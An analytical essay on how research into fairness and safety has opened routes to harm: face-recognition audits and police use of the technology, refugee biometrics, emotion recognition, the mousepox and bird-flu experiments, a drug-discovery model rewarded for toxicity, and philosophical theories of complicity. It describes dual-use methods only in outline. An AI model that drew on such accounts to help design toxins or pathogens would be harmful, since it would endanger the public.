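When an audit is narrow, companies tend to fix only what it tested, as the figures for gender and age suggest. A narrow audit can also make a task seem acceptable when nobody should be doing it. Raji and colleagues point out that guessing gender from a face can harm transgender and non-binary people even when the guess is right, but the earlier audits had encouraged companies to make these guesses more accurate.

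They also worried that testing a finished product reveals little about how a company made it. A company might make its product equally accurate for everyone by collecting images of people's faces without permission.

Even a careful researcher has to trade representation against privacy. The researchers wanted equal numbers of Black and white celebrities in their test, but the collection they drew from contained far fewer Black people. A photograph of a Black person was therefore twice as likely to be used as one of a white person, so the people the researchers most wanted to include lost more privacy.

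Sorting people into groups was another concern. Raji and colleagues had balanced their celebrities by gender and ethnicity, but the darker-skinned men were 41 on average and the lighter-skinned women 32, so a difference in accuracy between them might partly reflect age. Their two gender categories also left some people out.

Being open about an audit makes it more convincing but easier to evade. A company that knows which photographs the auditors used can train its software on them, and it can also make its product harder to test. After the earlier audits, IBM removed face recognition from its public service and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall, though business customers might still have been using the software.

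Raji and colleagues concluded that an audit can justify stopping a product but is never enough to approve one. This mattered at the time because several proposed US laws would have used audit results like theirs to decide which products were acceptable.

### Whose faces the companies collected

Companies that wanted face recognition to work better on darker skin needed more pictures of darker-skinned people, and some took shortcuts to get them. IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs that Flickr users had posted under licences allowing reuse. Neither the users nor the people in the pictures had agreed to take part in face recognition research. Toft Djanegara recounts in *How do we want to be recognized?* that Google's contractors sought face scans from Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta, paying them with five-dollar Starbucks gift cards. In Zimbabwe, a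 startup signed a deal with the government for access to millions of citizens' faces through street cameras, transport hubs and a national database. Licences that let communities control their data are one response to such deals.

Toft Djanegara connects these efforts to "predatory inclusion", a term from the historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's work on housing. American lenders had long refused mortgages to Black buyers, and in the late 1960s the federal government began insuring more mortgages for them. Lenders and estate agents then sold many Black families run-down houses that they could not afford to repair. When a family defaulted, the government covered the lender's loss. The families could now get mortgages, but many ended up worse off. Toft Djanegara uses the term more generally for supposedly inclusive programmes that do marginalised people more harm than good.

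The gift cards fit this description fairly well, since a large company got a permanent record of someone's face in exchange for a gift card worth a few cups of coffee. The auditors fit it poorly, because they had no stake in selling the products and their first test used portraits of public officials. Their work created a demand for more diverse faces, which other people then met in bad ways.

Other researchers trying to reduce bias built systems that first estimate a person's race or gender and then use the estimate to recognise the face more accurately. A police force could use the first step alone to pick out members of an ethnic group. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Chinese authorities were using face recognition to look for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. This case is not evidence that fairness research supplied the tool, since a government that wants to single out a minority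 has its own reasons to build one.

### Did the audits restrain the technology?

The best reply to Hassein is that errors also hurt people, and that the audits gave opponents of face recognition findings they could use. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a store chain whose system wrongly flagged customers, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. Because of these false matches, staff confronted shoppers, banned some and searched an 11-year-old girl. US regulators barred the chain from using face recognition in its stores for five years. Most known wrongful matches and arrests have involved non-white people, though police also jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months.

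Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and civil rights groups cited it in a similar appeal to Axon, which makes police equipment. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies about police use of the technology. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. The protests probably explain the timing, since all three companies acted within days of each other and more than two years after the first audit. But the audits had given critics a specific objection that the companies found hard to dismiss.

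Police had other suppliers, however. British forces run about 25,000 searches a month against a database of more than 19 million custody photographs, using an algorithm from Cognitec, a company that none of these audits covered. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the algorithm, whose main measure was the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for someone outside the database that still return a match. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

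These figures apply to one threshold setting. The software scores how alike two faces are, and the operator chooses the lowest score that counts as a match, called the threshold. With a lower threshold, police find more of the people they are looking for but also get more false matches. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the laboratory found the rates above at a lower threshold. Computer Weekly reported a similar result from earlier tests of live face recognition, in which significantly more Black people than white or Asian people had false matches once the threshold was low enough.

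Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to keep using the database's biased system, complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The data regulator, the ICO, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have been told about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and the police. The lobbying fits poorly with Hassein's expectation that the state would want software that recognises Black people reliably. These forces preferred more leads, even if more of them were wrong.

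The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls it "highly accurate and without bias" and says forces can start using it next year. The announcement also describes an £11 million investment to triple the number of vans with live face-recognition cameras, and plans for a watchdog and a law limiting police use. If the new algorithm performs as described, fewer innocent Black women will come under suspicion, and the government will find it easier to defend a much larger system.

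### What accuracy leaves unchanged

A week after that announcement, the police inspectorate reported problems that a better algorithm would not solve. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarising coverage in The Guardian, says that some investigators did not know they needed other evidence before acting on a match. Officers also uploaded photographs that were blurred or showed several faces.

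The choice of whom to scan also matters. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone with a phone and search for the face on the spot. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports that people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned in 2025, but 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested there. The numbers are small, at 257 adults and 14 children, and they don't explain why officers chose each person. But officers choose before the software runs, so perfect accuracy would not remove the disparity. This supports Hassein's main point better than any error rate does.

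But the technology also makes arrests possible. The Home Office says fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, including of people wanted for rape and kidnapping. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, though a before-and-after comparison can't show that the cameras caused the drop. Residents of heavily policed areas are also victims of crime, and Hassein's essay leaves out what they might gain from better identification.

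In the United States, immigration agencies have moved facial recognition from the border to the streets. In 2017 Hassein pointed to a government plan to use people's faces to identify every airline passenger leaving the country. By July 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using repurposed border technology to identify migrants and protesters, according to Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025). Early in 2026 the government sent thousands of immigration agents to Minnesota, where they used an app called Mobile Fortify to compare people's faces with several government databases.

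Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) point out in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that agents don't know people's immigration status when they first meet them, so they scan citizens too. Writing as advocates, they argue that Black migrants are at particular risk because the authorities watch them more closely and the software is less reliable on their faces. Minneapolis officials estimate that the whole operation led to 4,000 arrests, but this figure does not show how many began with a scan.

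Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE also plans to give other police forces, possibly more than a thousand agencies, an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face. ICE is also connecting its enforcement databases (Kimery, 2026, *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*), which makes each face match more useful to it.

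Buolamwini and Gebru's audit caused little of this. American police were already using face recognition widely before it, and the British system stayed biased for years afterward. The argument that inclusion work makes Black people easier to watch is stronger for algorithms not yet in use, such as the Home Office's replacement, because public criticism of bias helped create demand for them.

### Registering the Rohingya

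Aid agencies have had a more direct role in collecting data that later reached a hostile government. Myanmar denies citizenship to most Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh after the army attacked their villages in 2017. From 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, registered the refugees jointly with Bangladesh and recorded their fingerprints and irises in a system it had developed with the consulting firm Accenture. The refugees received a card for claiming aid, which for most was their first identity document.

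Bangladesh then gave refugees' data to Myanmar so that officials there could decide whom to take back. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names, along with biometric and other details. UNHCR replied that its staff had asked each family for permission to share the data, and that people who refused still received aid. But nearly all of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said they had thought they were registering for aid, and that nobody had mentioned Myanmar.

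The best-documented harm is the disclosure itself. People who had fled a government lost control over what it knew about them, many apparently without realising it. Some told Human Rights Watch they had gone into hiding for fear of being sent back. Attempts to start organised returns in 2018 and 2019 failed because no refugees volunteered to go. There is still a fear that Myanmar's army will use the records to persecute people who return, or their relatives.

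### The records left in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of several biometric systems that foreign governments had built or paid for. Some had never been inclusion work, such as the handheld scanners the US military had used to identify insurgents and vet Afghans who worked with its forces. The Afghan government's electronic identity card and its payroll system for soldiers and police had more ordinary purposes. The United States paid for the payroll system, which was meant to get wages to real soldiers and stop commanders from collecting pay for nonexistent "ghost soldiers".

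To do this, the system had to establish each soldier's identity. MIT Technology Review reported that the system held about half a million records, including the names of soldiers' relatives and of the elders who had vouched for them. Whether or not its designers should have foreseen a Taliban victory, they had assembled a list of people the Taliban might want to find, along with information that could help locate them.

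Human Rights Watch concluded in November 2021 that the Taliban had killed or forcibly disappeared more than 100 former members of the security forces in four provinces, and had used employment records left behind by the old government to identify people. The evidence that the Taliban used biometric data is weaker. In 2022 Human Rights Watch said only that its research suggested they might have done so in some cases. A paper staff list can be enough to get someone killed, so it is hard to know how much the fingerprints and iris scans added to the danger.

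### From autism aid to market research

In the 2000s Rana el Kaliouby, a computer scientist at Cambridge and later at the MIT Media Lab, developed emotion recognition software that tried to read people's feelings from their facial movements. She and her MIT colleague Rosalind Picard wanted to help autistic people, who could wear a small camera and receive hints about what others were feeling. El Kaliouby and Picard later took the technology to new customers themselves.

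Companies that sponsored the Media Lab saw other uses, such as measuring how people reacted to advertisements. In 2009 el Kaliouby and Picard founded a company, Affectiva, which soon focused on market research and later on monitoring drivers. El Kaliouby has said that the company turned down a $40 million investment connected to an intelligence agency because she did not want the software used for surveillance. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru cited Affectiva as an example of a company that tried to identify emotions from faces, and cited other researchers for work on autism.

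Turning down one investor did not stop police elsewhere from using emotion recognition. In 2021 a software engineer told the BBC that he had installed emotion-recognition cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, where the authorities tested them on Uyghurs. The BBC withheld the name of his company. His account is evidence of a harmful use of emotion recognition, but it does not show any link between the software and the autism research.

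The technology's flaws are better documented. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and often scowl for other reasons. In 2018 the researcher Lauren Rhue tested products from Face++ and Microsoft on official photographs of basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to a similar degree, and Microsoft's product rated Black players as more contemptuous. An employer who relied on such scores could treat Black applicants unfairly, though Rhue did not study hiring decisions.

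Better training data might reduce that kind of bias, but it would not make a scowl a reliable sign of anger. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop its software from guessing people's emotions and gender. The European Union has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical and safety purposes. Those exceptions could still allow an aid like the one el Kaliouby and Picard first had in mind.

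## How has protective research in biology and chemistry opened routes to weapons?

Face recognition and chatbots do most of their harm through ordinary use by companies and governments, but in biology and chemistry, critics mainly fear that a single result could help someone make a weapon that kills a great many people. Well-known cases include an Australian experiment on mousepox, two studies of bird flu, and a drug company's demonstration that its safety software could propose poisons. No attack is publicly known to have used any of this work, so the arguments are about risks that researchers took or should have noticed.

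### The mousepox experiment

Around the turn of the century, Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw were trying to develop a virus that would control pests in Australia by making them infertile. As part of this work, they altered the virus that causes mousepox, a disease that affects mice but not people. The altered virus was much deadlier than they wanted, and killed even mice they had vaccinated against ordinary mousepox.

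This was alarming because mousepox is related to smallpox, which health workers had eradicated by 1980. Few people are still immune to smallpox, so governments would have to rely on vaccines if it returned. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains the fear that someone could make a similar change to smallpox and produce a virus that the vaccine did not stop. Whether this would work in people is a guess based on a different virus in mice, and nobody could responsibly test it.

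According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, Jackson and Ramshaw told reviewers before the experiment that they might create a virus lethal to the mice. They thought this was unlikely because earlier test mice had been genetically resistant to mousepox. Two committees reviewed the proposal, one at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and one that advised the government on genetic engineering. Jackson recalled that neither raised concerns beyond routine containment. The reviewers seem to have considered the risk of escape, but not what a weapons maker might learn from the experiment.

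Jackson also pointed out that four earlier papers had reported a similar effect in a related virus. If so, his paper gave a weapons maker less new information than the headlines suggested. But those papers make it harder to call the result unforeseeable, since specialists could have read them.

The researchers took more care once they had the result. They consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress it. The head of CSIRO contacted the Australian government, which found no breach of the international treaty against biological weapons and did not object to publication. The treaty test was easy to pass, because the treaty bans only agents with no peaceful or defensive justification. The government also worried that another group might change a contagious virus in the same way without realising the danger. That concern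 is a good reason to warn other scientists, but a weaker one for publishing the full method.

In January 2001 the scientists issued a press release that warned about biological weapons, called for stronger treaties and defended their decision to publish. *Publish and Perish?*, in the East Bay Express, called this openness "almost unheard of". The paper appeared in the *Journal of Virology* the following month.

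The Federation of American Scientists asks students whether official approval cleared Jackson and Ramshaw of responsibility. The approval counts in their favour because they disclosed the danger they knew about and sought advice when the result was worse than expected. But a committee that has only checked containment has not decided whether a finding will help someone make a weapon, so researchers still have to judge that themselves. The later consultations are better evidence that the pair acted responsibly, though by then they could only decide what to publish.

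The publicity helped to end the project. Some journalists asked why anyone had done such risky research, while others praised the scientists for being open about it. CSIRO stopped letting its staff give interviews and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, ended the research before it was complete. The project never produced the pest control that was supposed to justify the risk, and its result is still in print.

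### The bird flu studies

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two groups reported making versions that could spread between ferrets, which researchers use to predict how flu will behave in people. Ron Fouchier led the group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

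Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic. Supporters argued that if health officials knew which changes to watch for, they could recognise a dangerous strain early and begin work on a vaccine. The two researchers therefore had a protective purpose, but unlike the mousepox team, they had set out to produce the dangerous property and could not claim afterwards that it had surprised them.

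Most of the public argument was about whether to publish. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended that the journals leave out some experimental details. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board had no legal power to enforce this. The papers still did not appear while the dispute continued, and board member Michael Osterholm called them "the two most famous unpublished manuscripts in modern life science history", according to Science News' *Designer Flu*.

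In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work that might create more such strains, but the pause lasted about a year. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reports that the World Health Organization convened flu and public health experts in February, then recommended full publication once the researchers had dealt with concerns about security and public communication. At the end of March the US board considered revised papers and new information about the risks and benefits, and voted, though not unanimously, to support publishing both in full. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

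The viruses already existed by the time the board became involved. Leaving out details might have made deliberate misuse harder, but it would not have prevented a laboratory accident. An accident would also leave the researchers in a worse moral position, because they could not say that somebody else had chosen to cause the harm.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, made the most direct case against doing such research at all. They relied on the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for medical research that judges drew up after the trial of Nazi doctors. On their reading, scientists may run an experiment that endangers human life only if it meets two conditions:

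- The humanitarian benefits are large enough to offset the risk.
- No safer method could provide those benefits.

They argued that the flu experiments failed on both counts. Even if a laboratory accident was unlikely to start a pandemic, a moderately sized research programme would put many lives at risk, because a pandemic could kill so many people. They also thought that other approaches, such as studying isolated parts of a virus or using a weakened strain, would be safer and would do more to improve surveillance and vaccines.

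If the alternatives really are more effective, nobody has to decide how many lives a vaccine must save to justify the risk, because the experiment is both more dangerous and less effective. Defenders replied that only an experiment with a complete virus could show that H5N1 could gain this ability. They may be right, but a health agency can prepare for a pandemic without proof that a particular strain could cause it. A natural strain might also change differently from the laboratory version, so a vaccine designed around the laboratory version might not match it.

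Lipsitch and Galvani were less convincing about the size of the risk. They called for a rigorous, impartial assessment but said they expected it to find the flu experiments unjustifiable. There was some evidence, though, that accidents were a real possibility. In 2014 US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. These incidents didn't involve Fouchier's or Kawaoka's viruses, but they showed that well-funded laboratories with strict rules still make mistakes. Later that year the US government stopped funding some research of this kind, and it did not resume until 2017.

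Some philosophers defended the researchers. Swazo (2013), in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, examined whether there had been reasonable moral grounds for altering the virus and concluded that the research could ethically continue. *Great Expectations* considers a different defence, that censorship violates scientists' freedom to conduct and share research. Freedom of inquiry is a reason not to suppress a paper, but it does much less to justify exposing the public to a virus, because the people who would catch it have not agreed to take part in the experiment.

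### Turning a safety model around

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited it to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. "The thought had never previously struck us", the researchers later wrote, in a passage quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

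The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to those that show signs of toxicity. For the conference, the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and one of its scientists, Fabio Urbina, had the software reward toxicity instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and unfamiliar molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

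Urbina said the work felt "a little surreal" because it was so much like the company's normal search for medicines. He and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program. They decided not to narrow the list and did not make or test any of the molecules. In March 2022 they published a short commentary with two specialists in dual-use research, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi.

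In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins writes that the researchers had left out some details and that the journal and its reviewers asked them to remove more. After the commentary came out, people emailed the company to ask for the molecules, and it refused. Ekins and his colleagues also briefed White House science officials.

In the commentary the researchers wrote, "We were naive in thinking about the potential misuse of our trade". According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons*, they had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but had assumed that these did not apply to people who worked on computers. The admission covers the years they had spent building models to make medicines safer, but not the demonstration, which they ran as a warning, knowing what they were asking for. Someone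 could excuse their earlier ignorance and still think the demonstration was a mistake, or the reverse.

Of these cases, this is the clearest example of safety work opening a route to weapons, because Ekins and Urbina reversed the component meant to protect patients. The mousepox virus became dangerous as a side effect of research with another aim. The flu researchers made a dangerous virus to study it, and their critics could at least propose other ways to prepare for a pandemic. A toxicity model has no separate dangerous part to leave out, because the accuracy that helps a drug company avoid poisons also helps a poisoner find them. Making the model less accurate to frustrate poisoners would also put patients at risk.

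A company can control access to its models. The researchers suggested letting outsiders use such models only through an online service, where the owner could screen users and limit what they generated. They also proposed a hotline for reporting suspicious work and better ethics training for science and computing students. Ekins said the company had not licensed its own software to anyone. But he also said the demonstration had used widely available data and software, so a single careful company could do little to keep the capability from others.

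### From a list of molecules to a weapon

Critics doubted that the demonstration showed a practical threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought it premature to propose regulation before anyone had shown that the technology could readily help make a weapon.

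Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* made a similar point by comparing poisons with medicines. Turning a promising molecule into a drug takes many difficult stages, which is partly why AI has not produced many miracle cures. Turning a molecule into a weapon involves many of the same difficulties. The comparison isn't perfect, since a poisoner does not need to protect patients from side effects or satisfy a regulator, but it is a useful check on the figure of 40,000. That figure counts molecules suggested by a computer, many of which might be harmless, unstable or impossible to make.

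von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that people could misuse such software but thought the danger from AI-designed chemical weapons was very low. Governments that want chemical weapons already have effective ones, he argued, so they have little reason to look for new ones. He feared that alarming headlines would lead to rules that slowed down medical research without stopping a determined attacker.

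He also wrote that practically everyone who had designed drugs by computer already knew that a program for avoiding toxic molecules could also be used to find them. If that is true, the researchers must have understood that the score could be reversed, which weakens their excuse that they had been naive. But they say they had never considered that somebody might want to reverse it, and it is harder to judge whether they are to blame for missing that.

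When people asked what the exercise was worth if the team had made nothing, Ekins replied that the software had rediscovered known weapons, which he regarded as enough validation and a good place to stop. That rediscovery is decent evidence that the software can find real poisons, but it reveals little about whether the unfamiliar molecules would work or whether anyone could make them. To find that out, the team would have had to go further towards making a weapon. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they had an obligation to stop once they could show a potential threat.

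### Intention, foresight and alternatives

| | Mousepox | Bird flu | Reversed toxicity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Control pests | Prepare for a pandemic | Make safer medicines, then warn about misuse |
| Foresight | Expected a small chance of a virus lethal to mice | Set out to make a virus that spreads more easily | None for years, then full awareness during the demonstration |
| Alternatives | Warn other scientists but publish less detail | Safer experiments, according to critics | Describe the risk without running the software |
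| What followed | The agency ended the project | A research pause and full publication | A public debate and a White House briefing |

All of these researchers meant well, so their intentions do little to distinguish the cases. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, suggests asking instead who could have noticed the risk and what they were able or willing to do about it. In the mousepox case, the reviewers could have asked about weapons before the experiment began. In the bird flu case, the US agency that funded the research could have demanded a safer design years before anyone argued about publication. Nobody seems to have asked Ekins and Urbina about misuse before the Swiss invitation, and they said that machine learning researchers did not have to consider it.

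This spreads responsibility more widely, but it doesn't make the researchers' own choices equally defensible. Fouchier and Kawaoka have the most to justify, because they knew what they were making and critics could name safer ways to pursue the same goal. Jackson and Ramshaw had good reason to think the worst result was unlikely. It is hard to see what else Ekins and Urbina could have done in their earlier work, since drug developers need some way to screen out poisons. They could have given the conference talk without running the software, but a hypothetical warning would probably have persuaded fewer people.

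The absence of any known attack is only limited evidence that publishing the results was safe. A government that used published research in a secret weapons programme would not announce it. There may also have been no known attack since 2001 only because such weapons are difficult to make. Whether a researcher can deserve blame for a risk that never led to harm is a separate question.

### AI and biological design by 2026

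Biologists now use AI to design proteins and longer stretches of genetic code. In 2025 researchers reported the first working viruses whose entire genomes an AI model had designed. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and could one day help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. In *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, Wheeler describes both the great opportunities and the serious security concerns that AI protein design creates, and reviews technical and policy safeguards. Ekins and Urbina found that protection and harm overlap in chemistry. The same may well be true in biology, because a model that learns which biological features are dangerous could help people avoid them or look for them.

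In chemistry, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, asked a group of experts to examine AI. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that some tools that speed up legitimate research could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It treats this as a risk, not as something that has already led to an attack. The group also expects the same tools to help the organisation anticipate new chemicals missing from its official lists.

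The experts paid particular attention to automated laboratories, which let people run chemistry experiments remotely and with less hands-on skill. Most of these laboratories are still in advanced research settings, but companies are beginning to sell the equipment more widely. The best criticism of the 2022 demonstration is that a molecule designed on a computer is far from a weapon. This is partly because making a weapon takes practical laboratory skills, which automation could make less necessary. The experts recommended that the OPCW monitor the trend, and they saw value in developing warning signs of misuse and sharing them with governments. Von Csefalvay's other argument, that governments already have working chemical weapons, would still hold, but it is less reassuring about people who don't have them.

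## When is a researcher complicit in someone else's wrong?

Most of the researchers in these cases did not commit the wrong that critics worry about. If they share the blame, the usual charge is complicity, which means responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed by another person or body, called the principal wrongdoer.

Imagine a researcher who publishes a way to make face recognition more accurate on darker skin and then moves to another field. A few years later, a police force builds her method into a system for tracking a persecuted minority. She has never dealt with the police and would have refused to help them. Whether she is complicit depends largely on whether complicity requires joining in a wrong or only contributing to it.

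### Joining in

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks people are complicit in a wrong when they join in it. His book *Complicity* (2000) discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when hundreds of aircraft started a firestorm that would have burned the city even with one fewer plane. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, none of the airmen would be responsible for the destruction.

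Kutz argues that people are accountable for the wrongs they intentionally take part in, however little their own part changed the result. A person has a "participatory intention" when she means to do her part in something a group is doing together. A navigator who plots the route for a bombing raid has this intention even though he drops no bombs, so Kutz holds him responsible along with the rest of the crew.

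Kutz's principle does not make the face-recognition researcher complicit, because she did not intend to take part in tracking a minority. She took part in a research project, and perhaps in a wider effort to make AI fairer, but neither included such tracking. She and the police officers who read her paper had no shared project.

The researcher's position would be different if she had worked for the company that sold the system. According to reading notes by the blogger georgia15, one of Kutz's opening examples is helping to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. The designer doesn't want anyone to burn to death, but she still takes part in making the car.

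In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, the philosopher Herlinde Pauer-Studer explains complicity by people's professional roles instead of their intentions. She argues that someone can be complicit because their role depends on the norms of the organisation they work for. This could cover a staff researcher who takes no interest in her employer's customers, since her job exists only as part of what the company does. It would not cover someone who publishes from outside the company.

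### Contributing

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin think people are complicit when they causally contribute to someone else's wrong, or do something that could contribute to it.

Lepora and Goodin distinguish complicity from two other kinds of involvement in a wrong. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, and *On complicity and compromise*, the pair's summary of their book, holds each of them fully responsible for the outcome. Involvement that has no effect on the wrong, such as pardoning one that is wholly in the past, may be distasteful but is not complicity.

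Joseph Reagle, who studies online communities, applies the theory to technology in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*. In an example that almost exactly matches the researcher imagined above, he writes that someone who develops a better face-recognition algorithm contributes to the harm that others do with it, although she may not be to blame. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. An engineer who helps build such a system because her employer has threatened to fire her falls between these two cases, since she goes along with the plan without making it her own.

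The most general form of complicity requires only that a contributor knew, or should have known, that she was contributing to a harm. How much researchers should know is a separate question. On this theory, it doesn't matter that the researcher had moved on or that she would have hated what the police did.

A researcher can be complicit even if her contribution is not decisive. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, as when someone smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin who had no other way to get one. A contribution is potentially essential if the wrong depends on it in some possible scenarios but not others. Reagle's example is a back-up assassin, whose presence matters only if the first one misses. A published method is often potentially essential, because a police force that could not get one algorithm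 to work might turn to another.

### Enabling, facilitating and condoning

Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, also requires an accomplice to have done something that contributed to the wrong, but he holds that contributing in this way is always blameworthy. Lepora and Goodin allow for complicity without blame, as with a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. Mellema would have to say either that the teller did something blameworthy or that he was not an accomplice. If the face-recognition researcher did nothing wrong by publishing, she was not an accomplice by Mellema's standard.

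Mellema also separates enabling harm, facilitating it and condoning it. In the ordinary senses of these words, enabling makes a harm possible, facilitating makes it easier, and condoning treats it as acceptable. If the police could not have done the tracking without the researcher's method, she would have enabled it. If they already had a system and her method only reduced its errors, she would have facilitated it. If she later learned about the tracking and told a newspaper that it was a legitimate use of her work, she would be condoning it, and could be criticized for that even if publishing the method had been blameless.

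He accepts that accomplices are often responsible for the outcome of the principal's wrong, but he thinks the wrong merely taints some of them. He also recognises indirect complicity, which may apply to a researcher whose work reached the police through several other people, such as the engineers who turned a paper into a product.

Ehni's comparison with leaving a pile of stones about comes from a similar case in biology, in which a scientist studies how to modify cells and realises that his findings could make certain bacteria more dangerous. He publishes an article describing the technique in detail, and some months later attackers use it. Ehni then applies four degrees of complicity that people use in other debates in bioethics. From the most involved to the least, they are:

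- consciously contributing to an immoral act
- causing or encouraging someone else to commit it
- encouraging other people to be more tolerant of it
- disagreeing that it is immoral.

Ehni concludes that the scientist is complicit only through a weak form of indirect causation, because he supplied one of the things the attackers needed. He did not contribute consciously, since he never intended the attack, and he did not defend such attacks, make anyone more tolerant of them, or encourage the attackers in the usual sense. If the scientist felt guilty, Ehni thinks it would be hard to tell him that he had no reason to. Ehni also argues that even a low degree of responsibility for a fatal result may create strict duties.

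Ehni's scientist is in a worse position than the face-recognition researcher because he wrote out the harmful application himself. Most safety and inclusion researchers publish the helpful use and leave others to work out the harmful one. That should make their contribution even weaker, unless both uses rely on the same technique, as they did with the reversed toxicity model.

### Lepora and Goodin's blame function

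Lepora and Goodin summarise their theory in a formula that makes blame depend on four factors. Reagle writes it like this:

$$CB = (RF \times BF \times CF) + (RF \times SP)$$

- $CB$ is complicit blameworthiness, or how much the contributor is to blame.
- $RF$ is the responsibility factor. It depends on how voluntarily she acted, whether she knew she was contributing, and whether she knew that what she was contributing to was wrong.
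- $BF$ is the badness factor, meaning how bad the principal wrongdoer's act was.
- $CF$ is the contribution factor. It covers how central her contribution was, how close it came to the harm, whether anyone could reverse it, when she made it, and her part in making or following the plan.
- $SP$ is shared purpose, meaning how far her aims overlapped with the wrongdoer's.

If $RF$ is zero, the score is zero, which is why a teller with a gun to his head is complicit but not to blame. The score can still be positive if $SP$ is zero, so a contributor cannot escape blame just by showing that she never wanted the harm.

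To illustrate the function, suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1. The numbers below are invented and cover three people. The first is an alignment researcher whose published training method a government uses to build a chatbot that censors political criticism. The second is a dataset builder whose collection of diverse faces helps a police force track a minority. The third is an engineer at a technology company who adapts its product for that police force.

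| | RF | BF | CF | SP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Dataset builder | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Engineer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.84 |

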